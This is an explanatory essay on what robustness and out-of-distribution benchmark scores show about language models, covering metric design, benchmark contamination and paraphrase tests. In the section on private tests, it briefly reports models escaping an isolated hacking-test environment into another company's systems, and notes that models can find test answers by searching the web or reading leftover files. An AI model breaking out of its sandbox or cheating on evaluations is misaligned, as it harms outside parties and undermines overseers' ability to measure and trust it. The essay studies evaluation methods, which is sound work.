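# Does a model's score on unseen prompts show that it will act correctly on novel inputs?

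## What is a robustness score, and what is it taken to show?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. Developers collect a very large body of text, the training data, and adjust the numbers inside the program until it predicts that text well. Later training rewards replies that people or automatic checks rate as good. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the finished model. Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a set of prompts with a rule for marking the replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the expected answer.

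A robustness score measures how well a model performs on prompts that differ from those in its training or its first test, either because testers changed them or because they come from another source. Developers often read a high score as a sign that the model will also act correctly on the next new input, but that conclusion goes well beyond what the score measures. A benchmark holds a tiny sample of the prompts that a model will receive in use. People misspell words, combine requests in odd ways, and connect models to tools that send messages or move money.

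### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Suppose an online shop trains a model to decide refund requests, using 50,000 emails from its British customers, each with the decision that a clerk made. Another thousand emails from the same inbox would be in-distribution, because they come from the same source and the same process as the training data. Emails from customers in a country the shop has just entered would be out-of-distribution (OOD), because their source differs. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given is called a distribution shift.

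*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift formally. Let P_tr(X, Y) be the joint probability of inputs X and correct answers Y in training, and P_te(X, Y) the same for the test. If the two are equal, the test is in-distribution; if they differ, there is a shift. The survey adds that no model can cope with a test distribution that is nothing like its training distribution, and that a model can hardly handle all the manageable shifts at once. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which shift the model is robust to.

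Shifts make models perform worse largely because the models rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in some data but is not part of the task, so relying on it fails elsewhere. In the shop's old emails, perhaps nearly everyone who attached a photograph had received broken goods and deserved a refund. A model could then learn to approve a refund for any email with a photograph.

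A toy example that Yu and colleagues take from earlier work on invariant learning shows why training can favour such a rule. The aim is to predict a quantity y from either of two others: x, which causes y, and z, which is a by-product of y. A number E sets how noisy the surroundings are:

- x is random with mean 0 and variance E²
- y = x + noise of variance E²
- z = y + noise of variance 1

The rule "y equals x" is right on average for any value of E. The best rule based on z, the shortcut, multiplies z by 2E²/(2E² + 1), which changes with E. When E = 3, the multiplier is 0.95, and the shortcut's mean squared error is also about 0.95, against 9 for the causal rule. A developer who trained and tested only at E = 3 would choose the shortcut, and the test results would support that choice. If E then falls to 0.1 and the learned multiplier stays the same, the shortcut's error is still about 0.90,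 which is ninety times the causal rule's new error of 0.01.

### Three scores that can disagree

Testers have three common ways of computing robustness. Each uses a set of original questions, on which the model has accuracy O, and altered versions of those questions.

- Accuracy on shifted prompts: S = right answers on altered prompts ÷ number of altered prompts.
- Share of original accuracy retained: R = S ÷ O.
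- Worst-case accuracy over variants: W = questions answered correctly in every version ÷ number of questions.

An invented example shows how much robustness scores can differ. A shop writes ten questions about its refund policy and rewords each of them twice. Model A answers all ten originals correctly, then misses questions 1 and 2 in the first rewording and questions 3 and 4 in the second. Model B gets the same seven questions right in every wording. Model C gets five of the originals right, and in both rewordings it gets those five and the same sixth question right.

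| Model | Original | First rewording | Second rewording | Shifted accuracy (S) | Share retained (R) | Worst case (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 7/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| C | 5/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 60% | 120% | 50% |

Each score ranks a different model first. A suits someone who wants the most right answers on reworded questions, while B suits someone who needs a customer's phrasing to make no difference. C ranks first on the share retained only because its original score was so low, and it would be a poor choice for almost any purpose.

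The retained share has other faults. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the complement of this share, 1 − R, as the Performance Drop Rate, so that researchers could compare tasks with different starting accuracies. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the ratio treats gains and losses unequally when testers apply it question by question. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses in the average. The ratio is also undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not. *StabilityBench* (2026) instead counts, among the questions a model first answered correctly, the fraction it then gets wrong. By this measure, Model C loses none of its right answers and no longer benefits from its low starting score.

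"Worst case" is ambiguous too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the drop from the original to the single most damaging alteration within a group of alterations. For Model A that drop is 20 points, to 80%, although the model answers only 60% of the questions correctly in both rewordings. The paper's brittleness score measures how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from wording, rather than from some questions being consistently harder. For the three wordings in the table, the score is 77% for Model A, 9% for Model C and zero for Model B. By this score Model A is the most brittle of the three, although it is also the most accurate in every wording.

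Some robustness scores don't measure correctness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness in classification as the probability that a model's output stays the same after a small change to the input. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore score 1. When an edit changes the right answer, the model's answer should change too, which is why *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) separates good robustness from bad.

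Two measures of robustness can give different results for the same models. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Under the same kind of rewording, each changed its answers on about 19.5% of items, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. More of GPT-4.1-Nano's changes replaced a right answer, while more of Qwen's replaced one wrong answer with another. Averages can also hide rare, large failures, so *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that read images, reports both the mean drop and the largest drop across 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. A score such as "90% robust" is hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the set of alterations.

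### What a held-out test guarantees

The oldest safeguard in machine learning is the held-out test, whose items the developers keep out of training and usually take from the same source as the training items. The shop could set 1,000 emails aside at random. This test carries a mathematical guarantee, which rests on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let a be the model's true accuracy over all emails from that source, and â its accuracy on n emails that the testers pick independently. Then, for any margin t,

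P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 1,000, the margin is 0.043. If the model scores 92% on the held-out emails, the shop can be at least 95% confident that its accuracy on emails from that source is within 4.3 points of 92%. With 100 emails, the margin would be 13.6 points. The result holds whether the model uses a shortcut or a sound rule.

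The margin of error holds only if the items are independent and nobody used the test to choose the model. Fifty questions from one template carry less information than fifty separate ones. If the shop tries twenty models on the same 1,000 emails and keeps the best, a margin that covers all twenty at once is 5.8 points.

The inequality applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. Suppose that next year 70% of the shop's emails resemble the old ones and 30% come from the new country. Even if the model's true accuracy on the old kind is exactly 92%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 64%, if it gets every foreign email wrong, to 94%, if it gets every one right. A larger held-out sample from the old inbox would not narrow that range. To judge the model's accuracy on the foreign emails, the shop needs either a sample of them or a reason to think that whatever makes the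 model right on the old emails also works on the foreign ones.

### What the score is a measure of

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence, and evaluators of AI have borrowed their vocabulary. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. For the shop, that ability is a grasp of the refund policy, and a test measures it badly if a model that only spots photographs can pass. Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the whole of the ability. A test with no partial refunds or fraudulent claims leaves out part of the job. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so success on these questions would not predict success with larger numbers.

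Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome measured outside the test. The shop could check whether models with higher scores issue fewer wrong refunds over the following month. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive validity" for the form of criterion validity that concerns future outcomes, and ties it to performance in real deployment. Anyone who uses a robustness score to predict how a model will act is claiming that the score has predictive validity.

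Evidence for construct validity often comes from comparing tests with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two such checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not. The three scores in the table do poorly on the first check as measures of a single quality, "robustness", because each ranks the three models in a different order. A test meant to measure a broader capability has to leave more of it out. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review across several disciplines, reports that critics see weak construct validity as most troublesome in benchmarks presented as measures of general capabilities.

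### Performance and competence

The idea of a construct rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He recalls that babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Poor performance can also reflect a lack of competence, as it did with the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Researchers raised him among people and taught him sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking. Even with that obstacle removed, he learned some signs but never acquired the grammar,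 which confirmed that he lacked the competence.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which a sceptic might say is wrong for a language model. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to models almost only to discount their successes.

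Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, show that the second direction matters in practice. They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One task was to tell a grammatical sentence ("Rachelle had bought that chair") from an ungrammatical one ("Rachelle had bought that chairs"). In the demanding version, the prompt asked which sentence was more correct. In the easier version, the researchers checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The easier method generally produced better results, and the gap between the methods tended to shrink as models grew. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities they tested, but not for solving problems with a tempting wrong answer. The models had not been trained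 to follow instructions, so the size of the effect may be different in today's assistants. The finding still matters for any robustness score, because a reworded prompt can add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested, such as decoding a strange layout.

Researchers disagree about where a model's competence lies. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for it in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of words, and treating its replies to prompts as performance. That makes sense for a linguist, but the shop's customers see only the replies, and an ability that the model fails to show in use does not help them. Competence matters to a forecast about new inputs mainly because a model that scores well without the underlying ability is likely to fail when conditions change. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this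 with addition. A giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it could not handle a sum outside the table, whereas a general procedure could, even one that no human uses.

They conclude that both successes and failures are "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing or failing a single test therefore does not establish whether a model has the capacity being tested.

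### From a score to the right action

Suppose the shop's model scores 92% on emails unlike its training data, and the manager decides to let it pay out refunds by itself. Basing that decision on the score requires four assumptions.

1. The prompts were new to the model. If the same requests, or the same requests in other words, appeared somewhere in the training data, the model may have reproduced remembered answers.
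2. The result carries over to other new prompts. The test may have used misspelt emails, while the next email has perfect spelling and appeals to a consumer law that no test item mentioned.
3. The answers came from the intended rule. A model that approves photographs would pass for as long as photographs and valid claims go together.
4. Answering well goes with acting well. In the test the model writes "refund due" or "no refund due". In service it has a payment tool and a customer who keeps pleading, and it may state the policy correctly and pay anyway.

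Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a model may apply exactly the intended rule to emails it has never seen, in every country, and still press the payment button when it should not.

The best argument for making the inference anyway starts with a model that succeeds at many tasks that differ in topic, format and source and were absent from its training. Memory cannot explain this success. A separate trick for each task could, but then training would have had to produce a great many tricks that all happened to give right answers on material nobody had used to select them. One general ability is a simpler explanation, and it would also work on the next task. The argument is stronger when there are more possible inputs. A table of all sums of two numbers of up to twenty digits would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, so a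 program that adds randomly chosen numbers of that length without error must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. The study tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 variations such as paraphrases and changed settings. It counted a model as robust on an example only if its output was equivalent in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. Light rewording rarely changes a model's answers once a task is easy for it. On a dataset of film reviews, for example, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, models answered 81% to 94% of the examples consistently. If errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been only 33% to 54%.

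The result does not fully support the general argument. The researchers report that consistency depended mainly on mastery of the particular task and only weakly on the model, so a model's consistency on one task does not justify expecting it on another. Models with nearly equal accuracy could also differ considerably in consistency. On one set of yes-or-no questions, two models one point apart in accuracy were consistent on 78% and 56% of examples. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that ranking models by accuracy and ranking them by robustness give substantially different orders. The two findings can both be true, since accuracy may separate easy tasks from hard ones very well but still be poor at predicting which of two good models is more consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also did not test closed commercial models or changes that altered a prompt's meaning.

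The most basic objection to this inference is logical, since many different rules can fit the same finite set of answers. Suppose there are only 30 possible emails, each calling for a yes or a no, and a test covers 20 of them. A perfect score is consistent with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules that differ only on the ten untested emails, and only one of those rules is right on all ten. Real inputs are far more numerous, so a test leaves many more rules open.

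Taken alone, this argument is too strong, because it would also rule out learning anything from a driving test. Examiners trust the test because they know a lot about how people who can park and turn will drive on other roads. Millière and Rathkopf note that experiments on people rely on such background assumptions throughout, and that there is no prior reason to think they hold for language models. A defender of the scores can answer that training does not pick rules at random and may favour general ones. It may sometimes, but in the toy example above it favoured the shortcut, because the shortcut was more accurate on the training data.

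Test results therefore support a claim of general ability only to the extent that the tests vary in the right ways. If the shop doubles its held-out sample to 2,000 emails from the old inbox, Hoeffding's margin shrinks from 4.3 points to 3.0, but the photograph rule still passes. Testing the rule on twenty emails with irrelevant photographs attached would probably show that it fails.

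## How can testers tell that a prompt is new to the model?

A prompt can be new to one model and not to another. Even a riddle that none of the testers has heard may appear forty times in a model's training data. Most developers keep that data secret, so outside testers usually have to infer whether a prompt is new from clues such as when it was written. "New" also has several meanings, and a test showing that a prompt is new in one sense may not show that it is new in the others.

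### Grades of newness

A prompt for the shop's refund model could be new in at least four ways:

- It is a new item from a familiar source, such as another email from the British inbox.
- It comes from a new source, such as a customer in the country the shop has just entered.
- It combines familiar parts in a new way. The old emails mention gift cards and broken goods, but never broken goods bought with a gift card.
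- It calls for a new rule, perhaps because a law passed last week lets customers return opened software.

A random held-out test contains only new items from a familiar source. The list is not strictly in order of difficulty. For example, emails from the new country might describe the same broken kettles in the same English, and the photograph shortcut might work on them too.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated similar degrees of novelty in mathematics. They wrote 40 templates from which a program generates problems and computes the answers, so they could control what a model practised before a test. They then fine-tuned finished models from the Qwen series, training them further on a small, chosen set of examples. Practice helped noticeably when the test problems were harder versions of the practised ones, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising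 on an octagon. It helped much less when a problem combined two skills that the models had practised separately.

When a problem called for a new strategy, practice brought little or no improvement. For example, a model might practise counting the words it can form from a few letters by listing cases. The test then asks how many n-letter words use a, b and c at most n − 1 times each. Listing cases becomes impractical as n grows, but only three of the 3ⁿ possible strings break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

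Sun and colleagues controlled only the fine-tuning. Qwen's original training data is not public and may have included some of the "new" strategies. Testers usually use generated puzzles to test new combinations, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of such tests, found very few studies that checked whether results on generated data predict results on natural text.

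### What overlap filters catch

Contamination means that the training data contain test items or their equivalents. Developers look for it mainly by matching strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes one such procedure. The developers cut every benchmark item into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or word fragments) and index them. A program searches each training document for these runs, extends any match token by token, and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs. The developers then remove the matching documents. The highest rate they found in any part of their data was 0.026% of documents. They add that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

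That leaves a large gap. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the item "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The training data of another open model, Olmo 3, contains a task that asks for a function to turn a nested list of integers into a flat one, along with a solution. The two task statements share no run of more than three words, but a model that has learned to solve one can solve the other. The training task is a semantic duplicate of the test item, meaning that it poses the same problem in different words.

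### The search through Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) set out to count such duplicates. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. They searched a 1% random sample of its initial training text and all its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

To find duplicates, the researchers first ran the whole collection and the benchmark items through an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each benchmark item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1%. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the flagged pairs.

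Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. The researchers then ran published decontamination filters on the confirmed pairs. The best single filter, based on shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The filters may remove a larger share of duplicates from raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the collection and may have removed the easiest ones.

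Filtering also missed verbatim copies. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

The figures of 76% and 100% depend on a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. When they sorted the confirmed pairs by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same procedure solves both, once the solver thinks of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Many teachers would credit a student who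 noticed this with applying a known method to a new problem. Because the breakdown counts pairs and not benchmark items, we can't use it to work out how many of the 76% would still have a duplicate under a narrower definition.

The judge's errors also matter, because each item has hundreds of chances to be matched. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs and its errors were independent, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. In a check against 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The researchers used the second model to remove such errors. A stricter count uses only the closest match, which was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items and 28% of CodeForces items. The true rates may be higher, because the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test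 problem was a special case of the training problem, and the researchers did not search 99% of the initial training text.

### What duplicates do to a score

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of the items in one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes only one of the rewriting methods they tried for each benchmark.

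| Benchmark and training items | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, rewritten stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
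| MBPP, rewritten solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of clues, and the researchers rewrote them by generating a new story from the same tree. The model trained on duplicates of only half the items, but its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy hardly changed on True Detective, a different set of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

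The evidence that the rewritten items don't raise scores on related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not have shown. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles was ARC-Challenge, a poor match because it consists of science questions. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of short programming tasks, and there the rewritten items raised the related benchmark's score by nearly 12 points. The researchers acknowledge these problems.

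A simpler reading of the MuSR result is that the model learned to solve the kind of mystery that one program produces. Accuracy rose as much on the untouched half of the test as on the other half, so the gain can't have depended on training on duplicates of the particular items tested. Training on new mysteries from the same program might have worked just as well. The researchers did fine-tune on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo's data, which changed accuracy little, but those texts were not MuSR-type mysteries. The untouched half consisted of new items from a familiar source. A developer could truthfully report 87% held-out accuracy on it, but a reader who took that figure as evidence about mysteries in general could be badly wrong.

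In a final experiment, the researchers used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Of the most similar 0.1% of training texts, 40% were duplicates of a given MBPP item, so they estimated a natural rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the three models they tested scored higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without the mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

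For Olmo 3, part of that lead arose because the comparison model's accuracy fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. Measured against the comparison model's five-pass score, the gain is 5 points. The Qwen results don't have this problem. "Realistic" refers to the number of copies per item, which was based on MBPP because Olmo's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Mysteries made up 5% of the training set, which may be far more than any one benchmark's share of a commercial model's data. The experiment shows that a few rewritten copies per item can raise a held-out score, but not how much such copies contributed to any published score.

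### Private tests and tests split by date

A tester who cannot search the training data can write new questions and keep them secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that secrecy closes only one of five routes by which a model can get the answers. It keeps the test items themselves out of the training data. The other four stay open:

- The model may have trained on the documents from which the testers wrote the questions. A private genetics test built from published case reports has this fault from the day it is made.
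- It may already know how events turned out. If a question asks which gene will prove to cause a disease, a model trained after the discovery only has to remember it.
- The questions may be new while their pattern is familiar, as with school word problems that differ only in names and numbers.
- The model may find the answers during the test, by searching the web or reading files left in the test environment.

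In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues found their categories hard to apply consistently. On most points, two outside coders who used the categories to assess published evaluation reports agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

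Keeping test prompts secret also doesn't stop similar prompts from appearing in the training data by coincidence. The person who wrote the list-flattening task in Olmo's training data may never have seen MBPP, since many people would think of this standard exercise independently. The shop's private emails could also resemble text in the training data if customers everywhere complain about broken kettles in much the same way.

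Testers can also use questions written after the model's training data ended, which cannot be in that data. They also compare accuracy on questions from before and after this cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign that the model had memorised the older ones. *InteractBench* (2026), a test of competitive programming, tried this on six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their scores changed gradually as the testers moved the starting year forward, with no sudden fall.

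If a model's accuracy doesn't drop on material from after its training cutoff, that is only weak evidence that no test material leaked into its training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers from 26 months around the cutoffs of eight models and had a language model turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step problems. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on papers from after the cutoff, although the earlier papers were probably in the training data. They then removed key terms from abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. On an earlier collection of papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts from after the cutoff. On their own collection, the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points. When they had a language model rewrite the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a known drop, the drop disappeared.

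A comparison by date therefore seems to detect memorized wording much better than memorized content. This appears to conflict with the Olmo experiments, where rewritten items raised scores considerably. The amount of exposure may explain the difference, since a theorem that appears in one paper among trillions of words gives a model much less practice than training ten times on four worked versions of a puzzle.

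A drop in score at the cutoff can also mislead. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that it is consistent with "legitimate recency", meaning that the model may know less about recent matters. Prompts dated after the cutoff can still repeat older content. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, warns that contests are likely to reuse earlier problems. Similarly, an email that reaches the shop in January can contain the same request as one from the previous June.

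### Tests that only look unfamiliar

Testers often call a test out-of-distribution because the training data lacks something that a person would consider important. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in a field where the training data is open. Their models predicted a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. For each test, the researchers removed a group of materials from training, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on that group. They ran more than 700 such tests on five types of model.

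Most of the tests were easy. The researchers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they left out one element at a time, their best model scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%.

To see why, they plotted each material on a two-dimensional map according to how the model represented it internally, and measured how densely the training materials filled the area around each test material. In most tests, most of the materials lay in well-filled areas. One test used crystals of five or more elements after training on simpler ones, and had earlier served as evidence that large models gain a new ability to generalise. On the map, 92% of its materials lay in regions that the training data covered. But when the researchers left oxygen out of the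 training data, 87% of the test materials lay outside the covered regions, and R² for those materials was close to zero.

More training data helped inside the covered regions, but outside them it helped little and sometimes hurt. In one case, models trained without hydrogen compounds made errors five times larger on those compounds when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

None of the five types of model was a general-purpose language model. One was built on a language model and read descriptions of crystals, and it did worst in most of the tests that left out an element. The map is also imperfect, since it reduces many dimensions to two and some materials in crowded areas still got poor predictions. It would be wrong to apply the 92% figure to chatbots, but the problem with the label is relevant to them. "Contains no magnesium" sounds like a demanding condition, and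 for these models it mostly wasn't. Testers of language models rely on the same sort of intuition, usually with no training data to check it against.

### A shifted test whose makers' method became known

A test can be built to be out-of-distribution and still become uninformative. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about photographs, made by re-splitting an older dataset. In the older dataset, a model could do well on questions such as "Is there a dog in the picture?" by answering "yes" without looking. VQA-CP groups the questions by opening words and answer, and assigns each whole group to either training or testing. For a given opening, the answers that are common in training are therefore rare in the test, so a model that gave the common answer without looking would fail.

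*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed how developers had defeated this design. The answers in the test were roughly the reverse of those in training, and many developers published methods that exploited this, on purpose or by accident. The benchmark also had no separate data for choosing settings, so most developers tuned their methods on the test itself.

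To show how much this could raise scores, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the image and most of the question. It matched the question's opening words, then picked an answer at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, while the best published method they compared it with got 73%. On questions about numbers it scored 49%, against 31%. On all other questions it scored almost zero. On yes-or-no questions that resembled the training data, it got only 55% right, whereas random guessing that didn't favour rare answers got 70%.

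The test questions were new to the models in that none had trained on them, but the developers were already familiar with this kind of shift. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet distinguishes generalisation to what is new to a system from generalisation to what its developers did not foresee either. Once a benchmark of altered prompts is public, developers can train models for those alterations. A high score afterwards may still reflect a useful improvement, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle alterations that nobody prepared for.

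### Does it matter, if training covers what users ask?

Some people would object that newness doesn't matter, because a developer can try to bring every common task into the training data. The model then only has to interpolate, or handle cases that lie between examples it has seen. A customer with a broken kettle gets the right refund whether the model interpolates or truly generalises. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their project, and add that language models might be useful in practice even if their generalisation were largely shallow. They answer that developers should then state openly that they no longer keep training and test data apart, and that even perfect interpolation may not amount to true generalisation.

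The reply is strongest for frequent, separate, low-cost requests. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 emails a month, and its training data covers 95% of them. If the model is right on 99% of the covered emails and 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 97%, which the shop may find acceptable. But it makes 95 mistakes on the covered emails and 200 on the others, so about two-thirds of the mistakes come from the 5% of emails that the training data doesn't cover. If unusual claims also tend to be large, those emails account for an even greater share of the losses. A fraudster who learns which requests the model gets wrong will send more of them.

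Training data is also less likely to cover a whole job when the job has many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being familiar, independently of the others, all ten will be familiar only about 60% of the time. A developer who covers the individual steps may not have covered their combinations. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models gained little on combined problems after practising the separate skills. Developers can add failures to the training data as they discover them, and in the materials study more data helped within the covered regions. But they can do this only after the first failure, and they have to start again when a new law changes the right answers.

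Someone who relies on coverage is predicting that next month's requests will resemble the training data. A high score on strange prompts is poor evidence for that prediction. The shop would learn more by having a clerk mark the model's answers to a random sample of this month's emails, provided the mix of emails and the right answers stay the same next month.

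## Do answers stay right when only the wording changes?

Rewording a prompt is the mildest way to make it new. One customer might write, "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" and another, "Am I entitled to a refund on a kettle that was broken on delivery?" Both questions have the same answer under the shop's policy, so a model that understands the policy should answer them the same way.

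A paraphrase test gives a model the same question in several wordings. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model gets one wording right and another wrong, the problem itself can't explain the difference. There are three other possible causes. The model may be sensitive to the wording. Its answer may have changed by chance, because models usually pick each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Or the paraphrase may have changed the question. For example, "Can I return a kettle that broke?" is a faulty paraphrase of "Can I return a defective kettle?" because it also covers a kettle that the customer dropped.

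Testers can remove most of the chance variation by making the model always pick the most probable next word, or measure it by running each prompt several times. Faulty paraphrases are harder to handle because testers need thousands of rewordings and usually have another language model write them.

### Thirty-four models on reworded exams

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept the answer options and their order the same and gave every version to 34 models. As each model's answer, they took the option number to which it assigned the highest probability, so that random sampling did not affect the results.

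The researchers then simulated 1,000 tests, picking one version of each question at random for each test, and compared each model's original score with the spread of its simulated scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher on the original questions than on the mixed wordings, five had original scores in the middle half of the spread, and one scored higher on the mixed wordings.

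This count shows the direction of the change but not its size. The simulated tests drew on about 14,000 MMLU questions. Even if wording decided the result on a fifth of them, the standard deviation between simulated tests would be at most 0.2 points, so a model could be among the 28 after losing less than one point. Six of the 34 models also scored only 23% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%, and their scores on all six benchmarks were almost identical. They may have picked the same option number every time. Such a model can't lose accuracy to rewording, which may be why some of the five stayed within range.

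The ranking of the models hardly changed. On every benchmark, Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9, which means that more than 95% of model pairs kept their order. That order was easy to preserve because the models' MMLU scores ranged from 23% to 81%. Rankings of similar models are less stable. Romanou and colleagues, who also tested typos and stray characters, found that a single kind of edit changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

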